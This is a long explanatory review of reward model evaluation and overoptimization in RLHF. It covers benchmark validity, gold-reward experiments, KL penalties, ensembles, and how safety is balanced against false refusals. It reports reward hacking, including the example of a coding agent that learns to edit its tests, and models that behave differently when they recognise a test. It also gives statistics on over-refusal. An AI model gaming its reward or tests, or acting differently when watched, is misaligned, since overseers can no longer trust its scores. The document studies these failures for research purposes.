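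Malik and colleagues also used 17 of the reward models to train a policy with PPO. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped because they came from a different model lineage than the policy. Performance also dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model. Because they report the best checkpoint from each run, their results show how much a reward model can help, but not how long a policy can be optimized against it before getting worse.

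### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model's benchmark accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. The algorithm makes a response more probable in proportion to how far its score is above the average for that prompt. Suppose two reward models correctly rank the policy's usual three answers, one with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. They are equally accurate, but the second gives a training signal 50 times weaker. Multiplying all its scores by 50 would fix this case, but would be unsafe if the model also used the range from 0 to 1 for answers the policy rarely gives, because those differences would grow too.

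*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, where reward variance is the variance of the scores over the current policy's responses to a prompt. A thousandfold lower variance therefore makes the bound 10 times larger. The bound applies to both the true reward and the proxy, however accurate the reward model is. For best-of-n, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because only the top-ranked response counts.

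They tested the theory on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as the gold reward. Five trained reward models differed in how many of their training comparisons came from the policy's own responses. A sixth, artificial model was perfectly accurate in that it ranked every response exactly as the gold reward did, but it compressed the differences between rewards. Training on this model raised the gold reward more slowly than training on less accurate ones. In the first few epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the learned reward models raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward directly. Longer training could reverse the advantage because the gold reward leveled off sooner, and sometimes fell, under the less accurate proxies.

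After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in the gold reward, while accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, and Razin and colleagues built one of them to be accurate but slow to raise the gold reward, so the negative correlation is not evidence about reward models in general. The proof and the direct comparison are better evidence than these correlations.

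Variance also depends on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every user. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the best choice differed from one policy to another. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy and raised the proxy score most, but it was inaccurate, so the gold reward did not rise to match. For the medical assistant, the developers would therefore draw several answers per prompt from the policy they plan to train, and check whether the reward model ranks those answers as physicians do and gives them clearly different scores.

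### A test against human votes

Another reward model or a set of benchmarks is itself a proxy for what users want. An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), came closer to measuring what users want. It used nine reward models to train nine copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then had visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model scored 16 responses from the original Llama model, and these scores determined the pair.

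Over six days the visitors cast 12,190 votes. The trained copies scored between 1172 and 1216 on the site's rating scale, with intervals of about 10 points either way, and the original model scored 1178. Four of the nine reward models, all of them popular and strong on RewardBench, produced a copy that scored no better than the original. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. Frick and colleagues' new benchmark, which relies on agreement with human preferences and on checkable answers, correlated with them at 0.77.

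The negative result is weaker evidence against RewardBench than it looks. All nine reward models came from the top of its leaderboard, so their scores covered a narrow range. Even if the true correlation in that range were 0.47, as in the earlier example, a sample of nine reward models would show a negative correlation by chance about one time in ten. The positive result is also weaker than it looks, because Frick and colleagues compared dozens of combinations of metric and subject. If 20 independent measurements had no relation to the intended behavior, the chance that at least one would correlate with it above 0.67 across nine models is about 40%. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing the measurement on one set of models and reporting its correlation on another.

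They also found that a reward model's score in its weaker categories tended to predict the votes better than its average score did, and suggested that a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any one domain. The pattern is worth checking on more than nine models because, if it holds, it would change how developers combine category scores.

| Study | What it correlated | Number of reward models | *r* | 95% interval |
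|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Benchmark score and best-of-16 results | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Kim and colleagues | Best benchmark design and PPO results | 14 | 0.91 | 0.74 to 0.97 |
| Frick and colleagues | Best benchmark metric and human votes after DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Razin and colleagues | Reward variance and early rise in gold reward | 6 | 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.98 |

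The intervals come from the formula above and assume that the reward models are independent. Many of the 113 share base models and training data, so even the narrowest interval should be somewhat wider. None of the intervals accounts for picking the best of several measurements.

There is less evidence about safety than about mathematics. Kim and colleagues repeated part of their study for safety with nine reward models. They used best-of-16 sampling on harmful and harmless prompts, and an LLM judge decided whether each response refused or complied. Scores from their benchmark design had a rank correlation of just over 0.6 with the results. With only nine models, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance about one time in ten. RM-Bench, an existing benchmark, had a strong negative correlation with the same results. A developer choosing a reward model for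 safety training would be unwise to rely on either correlation.

### Signal and noise

A measurement that tracks the target well on average may still be too unstable to choose between two similar models. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. It defines a benchmark's signal as the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models, divided by the mean score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores across its last few checkpoints, also divided by the mean. If models trained on different data have scores ranging from 40% to 50%, with a mean of 45%, the signal is 0.22. If one model's score has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point across its last few checkpoints, the noise is 0.022 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 10.

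Heineman and colleagues tested whether small models could predict which training data would be best for a larger one. Using models trained on 25 collections of text, they counted how often a pair of small models ranked two collections in the same order as the corresponding pair of billion-parameter models. They call this share decision accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. The ratio of signal to noise correlated with decision accuracy at 0.79 across benchmarks, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it.

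Removing noisy parts of a benchmark can help more than adding questions. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, the 16 subjects with the highest ratios gave decision accuracy 2.6 percentage points higher than the full test. Some of the noise probably comes from bad questions. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions contained errors, 10 were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Averaging each model's scores over its last few checkpoints raised decision accuracy for the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. This takes very little extra work when the checkpoints already exist, and the medical assistant's developers could do the same before comparing two training recipes.

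The largest gains came from replacing right-or-wrong scoring with the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. Heineman and colleagues express this probability in bits per byte, its negative logarithm divided by the length of the answer. Two small models that fail nearly every problem may still assign different probabilities to the correct solutions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the change raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 and decision accuracy from 46% to 77%.

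This gain is limited because decision accuracy compares a metric with itself at a larger scale. Bits per byte for the small models predicted bits per byte for the larger ones, which is different from predicting how many problems those models solve. A good ratio also does not show that the benchmark measures the right thing. Average answer length, for example, might differ widely between models and hardly change between late checkpoints, which would give it an excellent ratio even if it were a poor measure of medical quality. Developers can use the ratio to discard a measurement that is too noisy, but they still need the costly measurement to justify keeping one that passes.

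### Whether a test measures what it names

A test has **construct validity** if it measures the ability or tendency it is named for. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks and found recurring weaknesses in how they define what they measure, choose tasks and score answers. The mathematics example illustrates the problem. Because the human solutions were short, a test meant to measure whether reward models recognize correct reasoning partly measured whether they favor short solutions.

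In safety tests, general capability is especially easy to mistake for safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined each model's results on many capability tests into a single score and correlated that score with results on safety benchmarks. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks rose closely with capability, so a developer could report progress on safety after only training a larger model. The partial correlation in step 7 addresses this problem if developers also measure the safe behavior directly. Otherwise, they can learn that a test overlaps with capability, but not whether the rest of the variation in its scores is related to safety.

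The 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's account of how it tested the model, reports bias scores close to zero on a standard test of social bias. But the model's accuracy on questions with a clear answer was 72%, down from 81% and 88% in earlier versions, and nearly all the errors were replies that the answer could not be determined. A near-zero bias score can thus reflect either fair judgment or reluctance to answer, and only the accuracy figure distinguishes the two. The two rates in a refusal test need to be read together for the same reason.

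The choice of grader can also limit what a score means. Claude Opus 4.7 graded its successor's adherence to Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. Anthropic acknowledged that the grades might inherit the older model's biases, and checked whether the grader favored work labeled as Claude's. That check cannot detect a mistake that both models make because their training is similar. Regrading a sample with people and with models from other developers would test for such mistakes more directly.

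A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. In an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Opus 4.8 could distinguish tests from real use with 79% accuracy when asked. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, cooperation with misuse and unprompted deception increased moderately. The cause is uncertain, because suppressing one meaningless internal pattern reduced the model's remarks about being tested by roughly the same amount as suppressing those representations did. If awareness of the test is responsible, the model's good score partly reflects its recognition that it is being tested. Correlations among test scores would not reveal this, because every score would come from a test. The developers would need a costly measurement taken from real use, such as physicians' grades on a sample of actual conversations.

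### Models that nobody trained on the measurement

A large study may find that a candidate measurement agrees with a valid but more resource-intensive one. That agreement may not hold once the candidate becomes the reward, because nobody had optimized the models in the study to score well on the candidate.

The reward-model studies have the same limit, but it applies to the benchmarks used to evaluate the reward models. The studies did train policies on the reward models, but the correlations concern the benchmarks, which remain informative only while developers don't build reward models to score well on them. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed less for other developers' reward models than for their own, which they took as a possible sign that some of the outside models had become fitted to the old version. Other differences between the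 two groups could also explain the gap. Only an experiment that trains on a measurement and tracks the target separately can show how training changes the agreement between them.

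## Training experiments with a simulated true objective

To observe how a proxy fails under training, researchers replace human judges with a gold reward, which serves as the true objective. They train a proxy on a limited sample of the gold reward's labels and optimize the policy for the proxy alone. Because both can score responses quickly and cheaply, researchers can measure the gap between them at every step.

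### The standard design

Most of these experiments still follow the procedure that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, although the paper's GPT-3 models are now several generations old.

1. For the gold reward, they took a reward model with 6 billion parameters that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human comparisons.
2. They drew pairs of answers from the policy, and the answer with the higher gold score counted as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons without labeling noise, and they set 10% aside for validation.
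3. On the rest, they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimized a policy for one proxy at a time, through best-of-n or PPO, and in most runs left out the KL penalty.
5. They scored the results with both reward models, after shifting the scores so that the original policy averaged zero on each and rescaling the gold scores to a variance of 1.

For best-of-n, a single pool of *N* scored responses is enough to estimate the average gold score at every *n* up to *N*. If the responses are ranked from lowest to highest proxy score and *n* of them are drawn at random, the response at rank *i* is the top one drawn with probability C(*i* − 1, *n* − 1)/C(*N*, *n*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. This is because the other *n* − 1 responses must all come from the *i* − 1 ranked below it. *Rent-Seeking Language Models*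 (2026) applies this formula to pools of 256. For example, if four answers have gold values of 0, 0.6, 1 and 0.5, in order of rising proxy score, a single draw averages 0.53, best-of-2 averages 0.68, best-of-3 averages 0.63, and best-of-4 always returns the last answer, worth 0.5.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) points out that rescaling the proxy's scores doesn't change the result, because the calculation uses only their ranks. The calculation also works with human grades. If physicians graded 64 answers to each test question, the medical assistant's developers could plot the curve up to best-of-64 without more grading.

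### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. For best-of-n the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so 16 draws give 1.84 nats and a *d* of 1.35. They described the average gold score *R* with one formula for each method:

Best-of-n: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

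Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and can change with the proxy. A larger α makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger β makes the gains fade sooner.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2β*d*, so the peak is at *d* = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak's position, α/(2β), as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log *d*, so the peak is at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance.

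The paper plots its coefficients but does not list their values, so the values here are invented. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n reaches its peak gold score of 1 at *d* = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 draws. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.25, reinforcement learning reaches a similar peak of 1.01, but only at *d* = 4.06, or 16 nats. The gold score falls back to its starting value at 16 nats for best-of-n and at about 120 nats for reinforcement learning.

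Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n in the real experiments, about ten times as much by Lambert's estimate in *Lecture 9*, part of his course on post-training. Best-of-n searches close to the original policy, while each reinforcement learning step starts from the policy the previous step produced. A KL budget that suits one method is therefore a poor guide to the other. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two scores and reached a higher peak gold score.

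Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 draws, and it still fitted when they ran the experiment up to 60,000. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker, because they chose it after seeing all the data and tested only whether coefficients fitted to the early part of a run predicted the rest. That formula also can't be right near the start of a run, where its slope is infinite.

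*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) fitted the same formula to methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences between answers in place of a gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in *d*, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. Both describe a rise followed by a fall, and the choice between them matters mainly for extrapolation.

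### Other possible shapes

A flawed proxy doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample: a proxy equal to the target plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but preserves the ranking, so best-of-n never lowers the target. If the proxy's errors are independent and normal, the gold score also never stops rising, as with the first invented proxy in the theory above. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy reaches responses unlike those the proxy was trained on.

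*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which the true reward has at most one turning point as n increases in best-of-n sampling. Under these conditions, the reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In the last case, a developer who stops at the first decline would miss the later rise. This case can occur when a proxy scores good answers incorrectly but the very best ones correctly. Developers can use a pool of graded answers to find out which case applies for values of n up to the size of the pool.

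### What moves the peak

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy while holding the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons. Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and a later, gentler decline. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, so all of the improvement came from a lower β. Small changes in β have large effects because it appears inside an exponential. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from 16 to 55 nats and raises its height from 1.01 to 1.48.

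More data also helped, provided it was new. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely did better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while training once on 8,000 different ones raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran such an experiment with current models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold reward was a 70-billion-parameter model from the Llama 3.3 family, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then looked for the *n* that gave the highest gold gain in pools of 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. That gain grew in line with √log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons.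 For the smallest proxy, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for *M* and 99.0% for log *M*, so only the results for the larger proxies favor the square root over log *M*.

Under either form, returns from more data diminish quickly. Doubling the data from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons raises √log *M* by less than 3%. The fit held from 600 comparisons upward, which suggests that modern base models don't need the 2,000 comparisons that GPT-3 models needed before a proxy became useful. The fit also held, though slightly less tightly, with noisy labels that disagreed with the clean ones in a third of cases.

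The theory behind the fit explains why the KL budget should depend on the data. Aouad and colleagues assume that each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold value with standard deviation σ. A policy that stays within *K* nats of the original can then gain at most σ√(2*K*). The number of comparisons, *M*, also limits the gain, because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses. The comparisons give no information about other responses, so the policy can gain no more than it would by picking the best of those 2*M*, which is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2*pM*)), where *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* passes roughly log(*pM*), moving further from the original can't bring any more real improvement. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats.

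Nobody knows *p* for a real assistant, so the theory indicates how a budget should grow but not where to set it. Aouad and colleagues selected responses with best-of-n or reweighted them to imitate KL-penalized training, without training a policy. They added data only by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the results don't show what happens when a team collects more labels for the prompts it already has.

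The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and with almost the same proxy-target gap. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and other experiments suggest that capability can matter more. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied agents of varying capability in a range of reinforcement learning environments. In some of them it found phase transitions, in which the true reward dropped suddenly once the agents became capable enough to exploit a flaw. A smooth curve fitted to weaker agents would not predict such a drop. A coding agent could undergo a similar transition when it discovers that it can edit the tests.

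Developers can also move the peak by collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model during the run, as Ziegler and colleagues did. If *k* rounds each cover a distance of *d*/*k*, adding up their gains gives

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*)

In the invented example, four rounds over the same total distance would raise the gold score from 1.01 to 2.42. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add across rounds. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail for very short rounds and did not test it. Fresh labels leave the α term unchanged, so they don't remove the ordinary loss from noise.

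### Early stopping and the KL penalty

Early stopping means ending the optimization, or going back to an earlier checkpoint, once the target stops improving. The fitted formulas show how precisely a developer has to find the peak. If *x* is the distance *d* divided by its value at the peak, the policy keeps a share 1 − (*x* − 1)² of the highest gain under best-of-n and *x*(1 − log *x*) under reinforcement learning, whatever the values of the fitted coefficients.

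| KL divergence relative to the peak | Share of the highest gain, best-of-n | Share of the highest gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Stopping too early by a factor of two loses less true reward than stopping too late by the same factor. In the best-of-n example, 19 draws would give 91% of what 147 draws give. For reinforcement learning without a penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The last row therefore corresponds to a run about twice as long as it should have been.

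A small decline is hard to detect with human grades. Suppose the highest gain equals one standard deviation of the physicians' grades. At twice the peak's KL divergence, the average grade under reinforcement learning has fallen 0.08 of a standard deviation from its peak, and physicians would need to grade about 1,400 answers from each of two checkpoints before the difference reached two standard errors. At four times the peak's divergence, they would need only about 54 from each. A practical plan is to save checkpoints at doubling values of KL divergence, grade a modest sample from each, and release one from well before the first clear decline. The developers would miss slight declines, but these would have little effect on average quality. Rare dangerous answers could still become more common without moving the average, so developers would need to check for them separately.

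Using a gold reward can make much closer supervision practical in experiments. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, a gold check covers 10% of the training samples, or about 31,000 checks over 600 steps of 512 responses each. At half an hour per answer, a physician would need more than 15,000 hours to do the same checks.

The KL penalty did no better than early stopping in the 2022 experiments. When Gao and colleagues changed its strength, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty only made training settle sooner. At a given distance, the penalized policies earned a higher proxy score and the same gold score, so the gap between the two scores was wider. Replying to a question on Gao's Alignment Forum post about the work, a member of the team explained that the curves for different penalties overlapped, so stopping early could reach any point on them.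 The team had less confidence in this result than in the others because it was sensitive to training settings, and the reply included no data on whether a penalized policy and an early-stopped one behave alike.

Practice has since moved toward weaker penalties. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β by at most 2% per update during training to keep the policy's KL divergence near a chosen value. According to Lambert, developers now tend to use a small fixed β, and many recipes for training on verifiable rewards have no KL term.

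*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a test of weaker penalties in online DPO, which applies DPO to fresh responses from the policy during training. Reducing the penalty strength β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the best gold rating from 357 to 1,122 Elo points, and the proxy rating also rose. The strongest and weakest penalties corresponded to smoothed KL readings of only 0.06 and 0.89 nats, so these runs may have stayed in the range where the gold rating still rises with KL. They show that a penalty can be too strong, but not how weak it can safely be.

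### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

If several reward models agree on ordinary answers but disagree on exploits, developers can use the disagreement as a warning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the models' scores. The first takes the mean, worst-case optimization takes the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores.

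| Medical answer | Four scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.05 | 0.9 | 1.04 |
| Nonsense that fools one member | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 4.0 | 1.30 | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| Confident dosing error that fools all four | 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.00 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

The mean ranks the nonsense above the correct answer, and the other two methods do the opposite. All three rank the dosing error first.

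Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and saw no overoptimization under best-of-n with either the worst-case or the uncertainty-weighted method. Optimizing the mean did lead to overoptimization when 25% of the training labels were wrong. With PPO, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted methods reduced overoptimization, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. They matched or beat a single reward model in final gold score at every penalty strength. This advantage held across the model and dataset sizes in the study, although the PPO curves for the main comparison came from only three random seeds.

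Using several reward models takes several times the computation of using one, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate uncertainty with less computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a single reward model with three output layers on a shared body. In PPO runs with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold reward, this model reached about the same gold score as three separate models. It also needed one pass through its training data, while each separate model needed three.

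*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) tests a single Bayesian reward model, which uses probability distributions instead of fixed values. Three reward models were used to choose among up to 405 responses sampled from small Gemma models, and the standard model's choices had the highest proxy scores. Those choices scored lowest on the gold reward, and the Bayesian model's scored highest. A team choosing a reward model by proxy score would therefore have picked the worst of the three.

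Cautious scoring can penalize an excellent answer that is unusual, because reward models may disagree about it too. No method of combining scores can detect a mistake that all the members make. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues state their conclusion in the title of their 2023 paper, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*. The formula for correlated errors above shows how soon adding members stops helping, and three output layers on one body have even more in common than separate reward models do.

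### Splitting the preference data

Developers can look for overoptimization without constructing a gold reward. Lambert describes how Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2022. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model) on each half, one for training and one for testing. They used only the training model's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, but scored the policy with both models as it moved away from the original. The two scores rose together at first and then diverged, with the test model's score lower. Part of the apparent progress had therefore come from quirks of the training model.

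The divergence shows only the errors that the two models don't share. Suppose the target has variance 1, and each model adds a shared error with variance 0.5 and an error of its own with variance 0.5, all independent and normally distributed. If selection raises the training model's score by 4 points, the test model's score rises by 3 and the target by only 2. The training model therefore overstates the gain by 2 points, but comparing the two models reveals only 1 of them. The other comes from errors in both halves of the data, such as the labelers' bias toward a confident tone.

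A divergence between the two reward models is therefore good evidence of overoptimization, but agreement is much weaker evidence of safety. The split also leaves each reward model with half the data. Under the square-root law, this does little harm when the dataset is large, so the method suits a team that already has hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Training the test model on comparisons from different labelers, or starting it from a different base model, would reveal more of the errors the two models share.

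### A gold reward is not a person

The main objection to these experiments is that a gold reward model may make the same errors as its proxies. In the 2022 study, the gold model and the proxies all came from the GPT-3 family, and the largest proxy was half the size of the gold model. If the gold model and a proxy both overrate a confident tone, the gold score keeps rising even after people would say the answers are getting worse.

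An example from Gao and colleagues' study shows how far a gold score can differ from human judgment. The policy was asked, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With best-of-10 sampling, it gave the right answer, a sponge, which the gold reward model scored 0.48. With best-of-30,000, it gave an answer about a pothole damaging passing vehicles, which scored 0.55. The experiment treats the gold score as the true objective, so the pothole answer counts as better.

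Gao and colleagues reply in the published version of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that it probably underestimates more as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. They reason that if a proxy fails even when scored by the gold model that labeled its training data, it would fail sooner when scored by people. This argument is sound for errors that the two models share, but weaker for very strange text, which may be as unfamiliar to the gold model as to the proxy. Some of the measured drop in gold score could then come from the gold model wrongly giving low scores to answers that people would accept.

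Experiments with checkable answers avoid this problem because the true score does not come from a reward model. Frick and colleagues used reward models to choose among up to 32 answers to programming problems, then ran tests on the chosen code. They found overoptimization with many of the reward models, as the chosen code got worse once the number of answers passed some point. Kim and colleagues also measured overoptimization without a gold reward model, using mathematics problems where the target was a correct answer. The rise and fall therefore does not come only from comparing two similar neural networks, although these experiments cover code and mathematics, not advice or tone.

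The position of the peak transfers much less well, because it depends on the proxy, its data and the optimization method, and because a gold reward leaves out the difference between what labelers choose and what people want. leogao thinks this difference may account for most of the difficulty of specifying a good objective. For the medical assistant, a gold-reward experiment could show whether an ensemble delays the decline or whether more comparisons would help. The developers would still need physicians to grade the assistant's answers to decide which checkpoint to release.

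## Training experiments that combine helpfulness, safety and refusal signals

The gold rewards in these experiments represented everything the developers wanted with a single number, but a real assistant has several aims that conflict. A model that refuses every request has a violation rate of zero, so developers also measure false refusals and answer quality, and must decide how to combine the results.

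### Building the paired measures

To estimate the violation rate, developers need requests that the model should not fulfill. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had annotators write prompts that combined a risk category, such as criminal activity or unqualified medical advice, with a style of attack, such as role play or a false premise.

The false refusal rate, the share of acceptable requests that a model refuses, depends heavily on which requests are used. Meta used its ordinary helpfulness prompts and 210 borderline prompts that look harmful but aren't, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". It did not count refusals of tasks beyond the model's abilities, such as joining a video call. The model wrongly refused about 0.05% of the ordinary prompts and a much larger share of the borderline ones. XSTest and OR-Bench, two public tests of false refusal, also rely on harmless prompts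 that look harmful.

Meta's researchers then kept the helpfulness data at about 900,000 examples and raised the number of safety examples in steps from zero to about 100,000. The average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed flat, but false refusals increased on both sets of prompts. A team watching only the average helpfulness score would have missed the increase, because few ordinary requests resemble harmful ones.

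Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives figures for five models. The harmful and benign prompts cover the same 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic reports the share of harmless responses to harmful requests, and subtracting that share from 100% gives the violation rate.

| Model | Violations, API | False refusals, API | Violations, Claude.ai | False refusals, Claude.ai |
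|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.35% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 1.49% | 0.49% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.91% | 0.03% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.54% | 0.35% | 1.21% | 0.55% |

On the API, where outside developers connect to the models directly, Anthropic ran these tests without a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation). The Claude.ai website adds a system prompt that includes safety instructions. As expected, all four models available on the website had fewer violations and more false refusals there, but the trade-off varies by model. On the API, Mythos 5 did better than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on both measures. Opus 4.8 had fewer violations than Mythos 5 but more false refusals, so ranking those two depends on how much each error matters.

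Most of the false refusal rates are so close to zero that this set of benign prompts barely distinguishes the best models. Harder tasks still reveal differences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that, in cybersecurity tests with the coding agent Claude Code, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

The table also leaves out the separate classifiers that Anthropic runs alongside its models. Fable 5 itself refused the fewest benign prompts, but its classifiers blocked significantly more defensive coding work than Opus 5's did. Users experience a blocked request much like a refusal, so developers should also measure false refusals on the complete product.

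### Choosing among three checkpoints

Suppose the medical assistant's developers have three checkpoints. They measure helpfulness as the share of answers to acceptable requests that physicians consider useful. The simplest way to combine the measures is a weighted sum. With equal weights, the score is helpfulness minus the violation rate minus the false refusal rate. The developers could instead set limits of 3% for violations and 6% for false refusals.

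| Checkpoint | Helpfulness | Violation rate | False refusal rate | Equal-weight sum | Within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 2% | 12% | 66 | No |
| Q | 86% | 6% | 3% | 77 | No |
| R | 83% | 3% | 5% | 75 | Yes |

The sum selects Q, which has twice as many violations as R but is more helpful and has a lower false refusal rate. Only R meets the limits. A weighted sum also selects R if violations count between 1.67 and 10 times as much as the other measures. Above 10, it selects P. Few people could say in advance whether a violation should count 1.5 or 2 times as much as a false refusal, but the company would release Q at 1.5 and R at 2.

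Using limits can also lead to a compromise that a weighted score would not select. If R's helpfulness were 76%, it would still be the only checkpoint within both limits, but no weight on violations would give it the highest score while the other two weights stayed at 1.

R's measured violation rate is exactly at the 3% limit, so its true rate could be higher. If the test had 1,000 harmful prompts, 30 violations would be consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 4%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3%, the developers would need no more than about 20 violations. A limit should therefore specify the number of test prompts and the required confidence as well as a percentage.

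### One reward model or two

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) combined helpfulness and harmlessness data in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), workers chose the more helpful of two responses in one set of conversations. In the other set, they tried to provoke harmful responses and labeled which response was more harmful. Training on both sets produced a significantly less harmful assistant than training on the helpfulness data alone.

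A mixed reward model trains on all these comparisons with the usual objective, which has no explicit weight for safety, so the balance between helpfulness and safety depends on the number and consistency of each kind of comparison. *Llama 2* counts 122,387 helpfulness comparisons and 43,966 harmlessness comparisons in the public version of Anthropic's data. A team that collects more of one kind changes the balance, perhaps without intending to. The same polite refusal can win a harmlessness comparison and lose a helpfulness comparison, so the reward model has to learn to infer from the prompt which standard applies.

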